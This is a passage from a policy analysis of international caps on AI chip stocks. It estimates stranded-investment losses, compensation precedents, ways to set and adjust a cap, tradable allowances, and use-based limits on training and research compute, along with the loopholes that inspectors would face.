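*Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the latest total for the five companies' leases at about $1.3 trillion. These commitments are growing even faster than spending. Alphabet (2026) reported purchase commitments of $811 billion at the end of June, up $113 billion in three months. Meta's two figures totaled $421 billion in March, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its accounts, and had nearly doubled by September.

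Companies measure their purchase commitments differently, so the figures cannot simply be added together. Where prices or volumes can vary, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay, while Meta and Amazon count the least. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it can cancel. The largest published total comes from a Wall Street Journal analysis of nine companies, reported by 董 in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*. It found $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments and $1.2 trillion of leases, about five times what the nine had spent on capital projects in the past year. But the nine include the chip suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, so when Google orders Nvidia chips and Nvidia orders the memory for them, the total counts the memory twice.

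### How long the assets last

Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have lives of seven to 40 years. The lives of power plants and chip factories in the table are rough engineering figures.

| Asset | Useful life | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | About 6 years | Little outside AI, but a freeze lets them run |
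| Chips on order | About 6 years from delivery | Can replace retired chips |
| Data-center buildings | 7 to 40 years | Ordinary cloud services, which need less power and cooling |
| Power plants | 25 to 40 years | Other customers, if the grid can reach them |
| Grid connections | Decades | Factories or other large users nearby |
| Energy contracts | 3 to 26 years at Alphabet | The buyer may resell the power, perhaps at a loss |
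| Data-center leases | 1 to 30 years | The tenant may sublet |
| Computing contracts | Several years | The customer may resell the capacity |
| Chip factories | 5 to 10 years for tools, decades for buildings | Chips for phones, cars and PCs |

Many of the energy contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses none. Alphabet's contracts run as late as 2054 and have substantial early termination fees. A data center without chips would therefore keep costing money after construction stopped.

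### A half-finished $40 billion site

Suppose a developer is building a $40 billion data center in the United States and splits the money as Alphabet does, with $26 billion for chips and networking and $14 billion for land, buildings and power. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a GB200 rack costs $4.5 million, and at that price the site would hold about one million H100-equivalents.

Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out. When the cap takes effect, the developer has spent half the budget: $12 billion on buildings and power and $8 billion on chips already running in the first halls. The other $18 billion of chips are on order. Assume that canceling an order costs 20% of its price and that the developer can recover a third of what it spent on empty halls.

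| Rule | Chips the site can run | Loss |
|---|---|---:|
| Freeze on installed chips | $8 billion worth | $8.7 billion |
| Ceiling that honors existing orders | All | None |
| Ceiling announced three years ahead, with room for the site | All | None |
| Ceiling announced three years ahead that then shuts off half the site | All for about two years, then half | About $13 billion |

Under the freeze, the running chips need only about $4.3 billion worth of buildings and power. The other $7.7 billion has paid for empty halls, and two-thirds of that, or $5.1 billion, is lost. Canceling the chips costs another $3.6 billion. If the supplier insisted on full payment and nobody bought the chips, the loss would rise to $23 billion.

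The loss would be smaller if the site could buy older data centers' rights to run chips, leaving some of those less efficient buildings empty instead. An American site takes about two years to build, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a further year's delay costs about 5.5% of a data center's lifetime value. A new site that waited a year for its chips would therefore lose much less than one that never got them.

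Honoring existing orders would protect this developer completely, but it would greatly loosen the cap. At about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, each $1 trillion of honored chip orders would add 40 million H100-equivalents to a world stock of a little over 50 million. Alphabet's supply agreements run through 2032, so some of those chips would arrive years after the cap took effect.

Three years' notice lets the developer finish the site and use it for about two years before the ceiling takes effect. If the developer then has to switch off half the chips, it loses four of their six years of use, worth $8.7 billion, and the empty halls add about $4.7 billion. The loss on paper is larger than under the immediate freeze, but the chips would probably have paid for themselves by then. A GB200 rack would recover its cost in about 18 months even if it rented for only half the lowest list price.

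### A rough total

No company publishes what it would lose in a freeze, but company accounts allow a rough estimate. At the end of September, Alphabet had $145 billion of assets not yet in service, mostly computing infrastructure. It accounted for about a quarter of the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending this year, so the four together may have had about $570 billion of unfinished assets.

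| Item | Amount | Assumed share lost | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfinished assets of four hyperscalers | $570 billion | 50% | $285 billion |
| Hardware orders, excluding overlaps and energy | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Leases not yet started | $1.3 trillion | 15% | $195 billion |

The total is about $680 billion, or roughly eight months of worldwide AI investment. The three shares used to calculate it are guesses. The lease share is low because many leases begin years from now, and landlords may not have started constructing the buildings. Halving all three shares gives $340 billion, and doubling them gives $1.4 trillion. Both figures are less than half of the $3 trillion of headline commitments, most of which would pay for things that suppliers have not yet made.

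A stranded data center is worth less because it can't sell inference, so adding this figure to the net loss from missing inference would count part of the damage twice.

### Chips lose their value quickly anyway

Supporters of a cap could reply that owners will have to write off these chips within a few years anyway. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the price of equivalent capacity falls by almost a quarter annually and is about a fifth of the original after six years, so a cap that shut down only six-year-old chips would destroy very little value.

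But the average unit in the stock is only about a year old, if manufacturers sold about 33 million of the world's roughly 53 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Owners told to halve the stock would switch off the oldest chips first, but would still have to switch off some bought in 2026. Chips also don't always lose value on schedule. H100 rents, for example, rose during 2026.

The argument that chips depreciate quickly doesn't apply to buildings and contracts. Oracle's leases that have not yet begun run for 15 to 19 years, long enough for about three generations of chips. Oracle warns that the lease terms may not match its customers' contracts, so it could owe rent on buildings that no customer wants. Fast depreciation is therefore a good reason to give notice before a reduction in chips, but a weak reason to ignore the losses from a sudden freeze.

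### Owners with opposite interests

A freeze would raise the value of chips already installed, because their owners could charge more as chips became scarce. The half-finished site has about 1,800 racks running. Even if competition had kept their rental income down to cost, they would bring in about $2 billion a year. If the freeze doubled that income, the extra $2 billion a year would cover the $8.7 billion loss in less than five years. A developer with the same empty halls and no running chips would lose everything it couldn't sell. If a customer had already rented the chips at a fixed price for several years, the customer would get the gain instead of the owner.

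A cap could both help and hurt Alphabet. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, roughly five million H100-equivalents, and a cap would make those chips more valuable. But Alphabet has the largest published purchase commitments, so it might support a ceiling that allowed its existing orders and oppose a freeze that canceled them. Oracle has a large volume of leases that have not started, so it would have more reason than Alphabet to oppose both policies unless it was sure of getting chips.

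Chip designers would lose under almost any binding cap. If a frozen world stock needed 10 million replacement units a year instead of the 33 million sold in 2026, Nvidia's revenue could fall by about 70%. That is nearly $290 billion a year, based on the $411 billion that analysts expected for its current fiscal year, though Nvidia might charge more for better chips. Memory makers would be safer at first, because they could sell more to makers of phones and PCs.

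These divisions could help negotiators, because large cloud companies would have a reason to accept a cap that protects their existing chips. Such a cap would also protect them from competitors. Newer cloud companies, builders and chip suppliers would have the most to lose, and they could object that a cap puts jobs and half-built sites in particular towns at risk. Industry protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, which threatened much less investment than a freeze would.

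### Lenders and pension funds

Companies are funding more of this construction with debt. Fitzgerald reports that the four hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest 12 months from $209 billion a year earlier. 信報's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元* reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year.

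The largest companies could still absorb heavy losses. 鲍's *天量资本开支的“来源* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the hyperscalers' debts, minus their cash, average only 0.5 times their yearly earnings, compared with 1.8 times for American companies outside finance. The hyperscalers' shareholders would bear most of the cost. Pension funds would be exposed mainly through the hyperscaler shares they own, and also through bonds and private loan funds.

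Some debts do not appear on the companies' balance sheets. Meta, for example, set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana, and kept a 20% stake. The venture sold $27 billion of bonds. Meta's first lease lasts four years from 2029, and Meta promised to cover a shortfall to bondholders if it leaves early. If a freeze left Hyperion without chips, Meta would therefore lose money first, and the bondholders would lose money only if Meta failed to pay.

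Smaller companies have less protection. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave borrow against take-or-pay contracts with their customers, and Morgan Stanley warns that this makes the contracts hard to renegotiate. If a freeze stopped CoreWeave from installing the promised chips, its customers might not have to pay, and its lenders could lose money. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, expects the US government to end up holding the risk of such loans. That is one investor's opinion, but the government would find it harder to refuse help if it had caused the losses by signing a treaty.

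Guarantees spread the losses further. Alphabet has promised to pay other companies' data-center rent if they default (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Its guarantees total $98.5 billion, including support for power equipment and other arrangements, according to Rijo (2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet could take over a defaulting tenant's space, but under a freeze it might have no chips to put there.

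### What governments paid to close power plants

Owners would probably ask for compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts often deny compensation when a regulation only makes property less valuable. An order to switch off working chips would give owners a stronger claim than a ban on installing more.

Germany decided to phase out nuclear and coal power, and has paid for closures of both kinds of plant. It extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the exit was lawful, but that some owners deserved compensation for electricity they could no longer produce and for investments they had made because of the extension. The Swedish company Vattenfall also brought an international arbitration claim for about €4.7 billion. In 2021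 the government settled with four companies for €2.43 billion, including €1.43 billion for Vattenfall.

Germany agreed to pay the companies RWE and LEAG up to €4.35 billion for closing brown coal mines and power plants. The European Commission spent years examining whether the payments were too high, because some plants might have become unprofitable and closed anyway. The same question would arise for aging chips, so compensation should depend on the income an asset would still have earned, not on what it cost.

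Germany held auctions to close hard-coal plants, paying the owners who would accept the least money. In the first round, in 2020, it paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts, or about €66,000 per megawatt. One of the plants was Moorburg, in Hamburg, which had cost about €3 billion and opened only in 2015. A similar auction could make it cheaper to reduce chip stocks, but owners expecting scarcity rents would demand far more than owners of unprofitable coal plants did.

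The nuclear and lignite payments total €6.8 billion, or about $8 billion. The loss on the half-finished data center alone would be slightly larger. Full compensation for a sudden freeze could cost governments hundreds of billions of dollars, though they could raise some of it by auctioning the right to hold chips.

Giving companies notice can reduce the compensation a government owes them. In 2019 the Netherlands banned coal power from 2030 without offering general compensation. RWE, which had opened a Dutch coal plant in 2015, sought €1.4 billion. A court in The Hague rejected its claim in 2022, partly because the company had years to adapt.

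### The rush to build before a cap

Advance notice of a cap also gives companies time to buy more chips. If a rack can pay for itself in 18 months, buying one three years before the cap starts makes sense even if the owner must later switch it off. The incentive is stronger if governments divide the quota according to how many chips each company holds on the day the cap starts, because each extra chip then brings a lasting right to own one.

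Companies do not yet seem to be preparing for a cap. After leading AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Martin reported that analysts had seen no effect on demand for hardware. A credible announcement of a cap could quickly start a rush to buy chips, but factories could not increase output as quickly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in August that everyone in its supply chain was "really running flat out". At first, a rush would mostly raise chip prices and change who received the chips.

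The stock would still grow several-fold in three years. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast of next year's revenue growth from about 70% to 75%. If the capacity sold grew by 75% a year through 2029, the world's stock would rise from a little over 50 million H100-equivalents to nearly 400 million. Builders could also start more data centers than the available chips could fill, so a rush to build might strand more investment in buildings than it saved in chips.

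Governments could weaken the incentive to buy chips ahead of a cap by basing quotas on a count from before the announcement, so that chips bought later would bring no extra quota. Governments could also refuse compensation for projects begun after the announcement, while compensating companies for those they had started in good faith. Germany's constitutional court drew a similar distinction when it protected nuclear investments made before the government changed its nuclear policy in March 2011.

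## Choosing the level of the cap

Counting chips from before the announcement gives negotiators a fair way to divide a quota, but they still have to decide how large the total should be. If they want to spare commercial AI, they can estimate how many chips customers will need in a few years, add the chips now used for research, and set the cap at the sum:

required stock = research compute + present inference stock × (yearly demand growth ÷ yearly efficiency gain)^years.

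If customers want four times as much inference each year and each chip can serve twice as much, the number of chips serving them has to double every year. The rule keeps research compute constant.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, with 6 million used for inference and 4 million for research. The growth rates in the table are illustrative.

| Yearly demand growth | Yearly efficiency gain | Required after one year | Required after three years | Time until a freeze binds |
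|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 16 million | 52 million | 5 months |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12 million | 18 million | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 24 million | 226 million | 3 months |

The last column assumes a freeze at 10 million H100-equivalents in which inference may expand to 8 million by taking half of the research chips. If demand grows fourfold and efficiency doubles, customers fill the extra 2 million in

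ln(8 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2) = 0.415 years, or about five months.

If research kept all its chips, the freeze would bind on the first day.

Small errors in the inputs matter a lot because they compound. Raising the efficiency gain from twofold to threefold cuts the requirement after three years by almost two-thirds.

### Comparing the inputs with measured rates

The threefold efficiency gain matches the earlier central estimate, which had a range of 1.5 to 6. *Google's 52x AI Growth* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Google cut the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78%. If that took a year, each dollar served about 4.5 times as much at the end of the year as at the start, but cheaper hardware may explain part of the gain.

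Tenfold growth in demand is Sevilla's estimate for tokens worldwide, and fourfold is close to the 4.5-fold growth among Google's outside customers. With a threefold efficiency gain, the required stock after three years is 24 million at 4.5-fold growth and 80 million at the sevenfold growth in Google's total token count.

A single announcement can support very different caps, depending on the period used to measure growth. In October 2025, Google (2025) reported processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, more than 20 times as many as a year earlier. But it had reported 980 trillion in July, and growth at the pace from July to October compounds to only about threefold a year. With a threefold efficiency gain, growth at the yearly rate would require a stock of 1.8 billion H100-equivalents after three years, while growth at the quarterly rate would require about 11 million.

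The two rates also have to measure the same thing. The earlier estimate that demand for chips grows three- to sevenfold a year already accounts for the move to smaller models, and so does the threefold efficiency gain. Dividing one by the other would count that move twice. Token counts avoid this problem, but they don't include the extra computation that longer contexts require.

The number of chips now serving customers affects the requirement less than the growth rates do. If only 3 million of the country's 10 million H100-equivalents served customers, close to the share that Downing reports for Anthropic, the requirement would fall from 52 million to 31 million.

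A cap has an effect only if it is below the stock that chip production would otherwise let a country reach. If the capacity sold grows by 75% a year, a country that now has 10 million of the world's 53 million or so H100-equivalents would have about 75 million at the end of 2029, assuming it kept its share. Once demand grows more than about 2.3 times as fast as efficiency, the required stock exceeds 75 million, and a cap set by the rule would not constrain the country. Google's sevenfold growth combined with a threefold efficiency gain is just past that point.

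The rule also assumes that companies will hold research at 4 million, but a stock cap doesn't require them to. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an interview summary, quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models even if that makes it harder to serve customers. If research tripled to 12 million under a cap of 52 million, customers would get 40 million of the 48 million they needed.

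### The training capacity left under a high cap

A cap high enough to spare customers leaves a lot of capacity for training. About 32,500 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their rated speed perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

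If the country stopped serving customers, a stock of 52 million chips could carry out 1,600 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. The 4 million research chips could carry out 123 by themselves. A cap low enough to rule out even one such run would have to be below 0.3% of the country's present stock, and would end most commercial AI. A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish three such runs in 90 days.

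The largest models probably need more. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations. Completing that many in 90 days would take 325,000 H100-equivalents, so the research chips could still do 12 such runs at once.

A cap would have more effect on much larger runs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the leading company would finish a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations by March 2027. Completing such a run in 90 days would take 6.5 million H100-equivalents, so a country capped at 10 million could do only one at a time and would have to take chips from customers. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that developers can advance the frontier with far smaller runs.

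backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post argues that Plan A could let developers share better algorithms publicly only because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If small clusters are enough, sharing algorithms also helps hidden projects. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and that Fable, one of its largest, may have needed more. How serious the problem is depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

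### What a cap can still limit

Supporters of a stock cap can reply that the final training run is only part of AI development. A cap also limits how many experiments and automated researchers a country can run at once.

Dean's forecast shows how important those uses could become. In late 2027, the leading company has 15 million H100-equivalents. It uses 20% of them for training runs, 35% for experiments and 6% to run about 600,000 copies of its AI researchers. It limits the number of copies because running more would leave fewer chips for experiments. At the same proportions, a country with 4 million research chips could run 160,000 copies, and one that used an entire stock of 52 million chips for research could run about 2 million.

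Dean calls the forecast of how a company would divide its chips a best guess, and the share for AI researchers may already be too low. Anthropic attributed 12% of its research compute to AI-driven research in one week of July 2026. That would be roughly 8% of all its compute, twice Dean's forecast for that year, though the two categories may not match.

A cap does limit the total amount of research, but the limit weakens as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, the same 4 million chips could run 27 times as many AI researchers of a given quality after three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who says much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it.

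Whether a lower cap is worth its cost therefore depends on which danger negotiators have in mind. The table uses the 52-million case, in which customers need 48 million H100-equivalents after three years, and holds research constant at 4 million. The net loss is based on the assumptions that the price elasticity of demand is 1 and that prices would equal costs without the cap.

| Cap | Customer needs met | Net loss as a share of uncapped spending | Possible runs of 10²⁶ at once | Possible runs of 10²⁷ at once |
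|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 52 million | 100% | 0% | 1,600 | 160 |
| 28 million | 50% | 19% | 860 | 86 |
| 16 million | 25% | 64% | 490 | 49 |
| 10 million | 12.5% | 120% | 310 | 31 |

If one run of 10²⁷ operations could produce a dangerous model, none of these caps would prevent that run, and a lower cap would add to the cost without removing the danger. If the danger comes from the total research a country can do, lowering the cap from 52 million to 28 million would nearly halve the maximum amount of research.

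Each chip removed costs more as the cap gets lower. Lowering the cap from 52 million to 28 million H100-equivalents costs 0.8% of what customers would have spent for each million removed. That figure rises to 3.7% between 28 million and 16 million, and to 9.5% between 16 million and 10 million. A cap somewhat below the required stock is therefore a better trade-off than either a freeze or a cap that affects no customers.

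### Growing the cap on a schedule

Since nobody can forecast the required stock three years ahead, a treaty needs a way to adjust the cap. The simplest is a schedule of increases, which lets companies plan their data centers and does not require inspectors to measure demand.

A long schedule would commit the treaty to the forecast behind it. If a treaty raised the cap to 52 million H100-equivalents over three years, based on a forecast that efficiency would double annually, and efficiency tripled annually instead, customers would need 34 million fewer H100-equivalents than forecast. Companies could use the spare chips for research. If demand grew tenfold and efficiency threefold, the same schedule would meet less than a quarter of customers' needs.

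Setting the cap one year at a time would reduce these errors. In the three worked cases, the required stock ranges from 12 million to 24 million after one year, compared with 18 million to 226 million after three. Negotiators could start with 16 million and revise it annually.

Companies could still exaggerate their expected demand before each revision, for example by placing orders they intended to cancel. Governments could discourage this by comparing each company's past forecasts with what its customers later used. A country could also store chips in a country outside the treaty and bring them home on the day its cap rose. The treaty would also need a rule for cases where governments cannot agree on a new level. Keeping the old cap is safer, but it would let any government block an increase to hurt a rival with more customers to serve.

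### Tying the cap to prices or use

A treaty could instead raise the cap automatically when inference becomes expensive. A high rental price for chips would show that buyers wanted more of them, so negotiators would not have to forecast demand. But published rental prices differ. In mid-October 2026, a rule that added chips when an H100 cost more than $3 an hour would have applied under only one of the two measures described earlier.

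Chip rents also rise when developers want more chips for research. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% increase in chip rents in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data center and part of another, possibly at a large premium. A cap tied to chip rents might therefore allow more chips during a research boom, which would defeat its purpose.

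Companies could manipulate the rental price in both directions. A developer that wanted a higher cap could rent chips from its own subsidiary at an inflated price. Owners who benefited from scarcity could report low rents and collect the rest through separate fees. Counting only deals between unrelated companies would help, but many large chip owners also invest in the developers that rent from them.

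The price of tokens would be a better guide to what customers need, because developers do not usually buy their own models' tokens at market prices. But a company can keep its prices low and limit usage instead, as several did in 2026, and an index of token prices would then not show the shortage.

Tying the cap to the amount of inference served would create a different problem, because companies could inflate the index. If it counted tokens, they could make answers longer or add free summaries nobody requested. If it counted chip-hours, a company that served customers inefficiently would earn a larger quota than one that needed fewer chips for the same work. In either case, a company could also present research as customer use, perhaps by having a separate firm buy inference and send back the output as training data.

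Larsen and Dean count mislabeled research and work done on outside chips among the loopholes that worry them most, and warn that both could arise without any intent to deceive. They propose logging the user, chips, model and data for every job. They think that, with further safeguards, auditors could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead them. But 6% of a stock of 52 million H100-equivalents is about 3 million, enough for 96 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations.

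In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The same principle would help here, since jobs that are hard to classify would earn no extra quota. But an index based on use would still require inspectors to examine what chips do, which a stock cap was supposed to avoid.

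### Reserves for medicine and public services

A binding cap could price hospitals and emergency services out of AI, even where their use of it was very valuable. Governments could reserve part of the quota for them. The reserve should count toward the cap, because otherwise countries would have a reason to classify as many chips as possible as medical.

Even then, a 5% reserve from a stock of 52 million H100-equivalents would be 2.6 million, enough for 80 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. A hospital could rent its chips to an AI company at night, and a drug design company could train a general-purpose model and describe it as medical research. Slow links between groups of chips would make large training runs harder, but they would not stop experiments or AI systems doing research if these fit within one group.

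Governments could avoid most of these problems by giving hospitals money instead of chips. If governments auctioned the right to hold chips, they could use some of the revenue to help hospitals buy inference at the market price. Hospitals could then choose their own suppliers and would have no chips to rent out. A small reserve of chips would still make sense for emergency services that could not risk a cloud company cutting them off.

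### Tradable allowances

If governments issued a tradable allowance for each H100-equivalent, chips would go to the companies willing to pay the most. This would reduce the cost of a given cap, because a company with low-value uses could sell its allowances to one with more valuable uses. Trading within a country would leave the national total unchanged.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a system of this kind, though they want to save energy and help smaller companies, not prevent dangerous AI. Their allowances cover the electricity used for inference and leave training unlimited. A government would give them to large AI companies for free each year using the formula

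allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the amount of computation a company performs for customers, and the benchmark is the energy that an efficient company needs per operation. The government can raise or lower the assistance factor to reward clean energy or penalize past violations. Suppose two companies each do enough work to receive 100 allowances. If one needs only 80 and the other 120, the first can sell its 20 spare allowances to the second or save them for later years.

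Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their model performs less computation when allowances have a price. Without the allowance system, a company that pays *a* for each operation performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where *k* describes how quickly the benefit of extra computation declines. An allowance price of *b* raises the cost of each operation to *a* + *b*. If *k* is 1 and *b* is three times *a*, the company performs half as much computation.

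The proof assumes each company's supply of allowances is fixed, but the formula gives a company more when its output grows. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European Union's practice of averaging output over two years. Under that method, a company that met the benchmark and had an assistance factor of 1 could use 100 extra allowances this year and receive 50 more in each of the next two years, so it would eventually recover all the allowances it used to expand. It could even run useless calculations to protect its future share. The system would encourage efficiency, but it would not cap total inference.

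Free allocation is meant to prevent what Bornstein and Bedi call AI leakage, in which companies move to countries without the rules. A worldwide chip cap would make leakage less of a concern, so governments could fix the number of allowances and auction them.

Governments should not let companies save allowances for a chip cap. If a country's cap were 52 million H100-equivalents and its companies left 10 million allowances unused in each of three years, saving them would let the companies run 82 million in the fourth. The cap would then no longer limit what the country could do if it broke the agreement.

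A rich developer could also buy allowances to keep chips away from its competitors, or to take chips from customers and use them for research. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers with 20% of the world's compute could have about 80% within five years if their compute grew a third faster than the total. Under a cap, they could reach that share only by taking chips from others, which tradable allowances would make easier. Limiting how many allowances one company may hold would reduce this risk, provided regulators counted those held by its subsidiaries and by the cloud companies that serve it.

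Trading between countries would be riskier still. If China sold 10 million allowances to the United States, the world total would stay the same, but the United States would have 10 million more H100-equivalents available if the agreement collapsed. Governments could require every other party to approve each sale.

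## What limits on use would leave alone, and what they would miss

Use-based limits would slow AI research without stopping customers and cloud companies from buying chips. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would ban large training runs. Larsen and Dean would have AI companies move chips from research to serving customers and safety work. Either plan could make inference cheaper in its first year, whereas a binding cap makes it more expensive. The costs would come from the inspections that make such limits credible and, later, from models improving more slowly or not at all.

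### A ban on large training runs

The MIRI draft of November 2025 limits the number of operations in a training run. The last column of the table assumes one GB200 rack, about 180 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of its rated speed.

| Operations | Rule above this level | Time for one rack to reach it |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10²² | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve | 1.6 days |
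| 10²³ | Banned for further training of models that predate the agreement | 16 days |
| 10²⁴ | Banned for all models | 5 months |

To get approval, a company would have to show inspectors its training code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Existing models could keep running in monitored data centers, so people could still use the versions of ChatGPT they already had. But companies could not train successors on the same scale. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the ban allows.

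A training run just under the ban's threshold needs only about 325 H100-equivalents for 90 days. A developer with a million H100-equivalents for research would have to use nearly all of them for something else, most obviously serving customers.

### Moving chips to customers

Larsen and Dean would let research continue with a smaller share of each company's chips, as in their example of a hypothetical company:

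| Use of computing capacity | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The rest is customer traffic that the company later trains on. It counts as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before the change and 20% after.

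The company would have 2.7 times as much capacity for customers without buying another chip. It would also have a reason to sell that capacity cheaply, because running a rack costs much less than buying one. An owner with spare racks would keep renting them out even if rents fell well below the level needed to cover the cost of a new one.

The effect on the whole market would be smaller. The five largest frontier developers used about 38% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025. If all five made the same shift, customers would gain about 12% of world capacity. If customers already had half of world capacity, their supply would grow by about a quarter, and prices would fall by about 20% at an elasticity of demand of 1, or 35% at 0.5. The real fall would probably be smaller, because OpenAI was already giving customers about half its compute.

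Some research chips may also be poorly suited to serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". In the same filing, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased hardware that does not fit them.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent disaster and would use it to prepare a more durable agreement, such as Plan A or MIRI's. They published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

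### What customers would lose later

Customers can lose from slower research even if they keep all their chips. Gan models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers over 18 months of rapid progress. In one case, the developer moves chips from capabilities research to safety research, and customers keep their usual 45% of the compute. Better models arrive at most 1.2 months late. Customers still lose the equivalent of about two months of average service, because the delayed models are much more useful than the ones they have.

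Gan's assumptions also allow a rough test of Larsen and Dean's example. A developer with half the research compute works about 70% as fast, so cutting capabilities work from 66% to 20% of compute would slow progress by about 45%. To customers, 2.7 times as much compute is worth about 1.6 times as much, while better models roughly triple the value of the same compute over the 18 months. If models improved at a steady rate, customers would be better off under the plan for about 17 months and worse off after that. With the same extra chips but no new models, they would be better off for about eight months. The assumptions are illustrative. Progress in Gan's model also speeds up over time, which would make both periods longer.

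The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods, more efficient models and faster chips. Suppose that only serving software and utilization kept improving, and the yearly efficiency gain fell from threefold to 1.5-fold. After three years each chip would serve 3.4 times as much as today instead of 27 times, which is equivalent to losing seven of every eight chips. Customers could buy more chips, but perhaps not many, because the draft lets the United States and China jointly limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. If the two countries did so, the agreement would work much like a stock cap.

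Investment would fall too. If the five developers each cut the share of their compute used for capabilities work by 46 percentage points, they would free about 17% of the world's stock of AI chips. At the growth forecast for 2027, the world would add that much in less than three months, so the surplus would not hurt chip makers for long. Investors are paying for data centers because they expect better models, so the greater danger is that slower progress would lead them to invest less. In McCluskey's model of a pause, slower progress cut share prices by more than a quarter even though chips became cheaper for customers.

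### Where research and customer service overlap

A use-based limit requires someone to decide which work is research, and much of modern AI research is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates practice attempts, which is inference. A grader then scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so a developer that generates ten attempts for each one it trains on uses 77% of its operations for inference.

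Slow links between groups of chips would hinder this kind of training less than ordinary training, because the chips that generate attempts need a new copy of the weights only occasionally. Sending Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would take less than three minutes at 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster. A single rack with no outside link could also do enough training in 16 days to reach the draft's limit for existing models.

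AI agents make it even harder to tell AI research from ordinary use, because the chips do the same kind of calculation whether an agent is testing a new training method or fixing a bank's software. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that a developer could have its public model do research and then bring the results back into the company. It could also buy the research from a competitor's model.

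This could undermine the MIRI draft's exemption for existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that inference with the models of August 2025 could speed up AI development much. They added that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If the 12% of research compute that Anthropic attributed to AI-driven research in July 2026 is already too much, inspectors would have to examine what customers ask existing models to do.

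Ordinary customer traffic can also become research when a company trains on its customers' conversations. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record whether each request feeds into training. Companies would also keep the transcripts, except where they have promised customers not to retain any data. That exception would leave auditors with the least evidence about customers whose work is most sensitive.

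Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would avoid these disputes. But it would also restrict service to customers, as a stock cap does, and that is the cap's main drawback. They would exempt outside access, narrow safety work and narrow product development, and consider dropping the last two exemptions if those proved hard to judge. Without the product development exemption, adapting a model for hospitals might count against a company's research allowance.

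### How well inspectors can check

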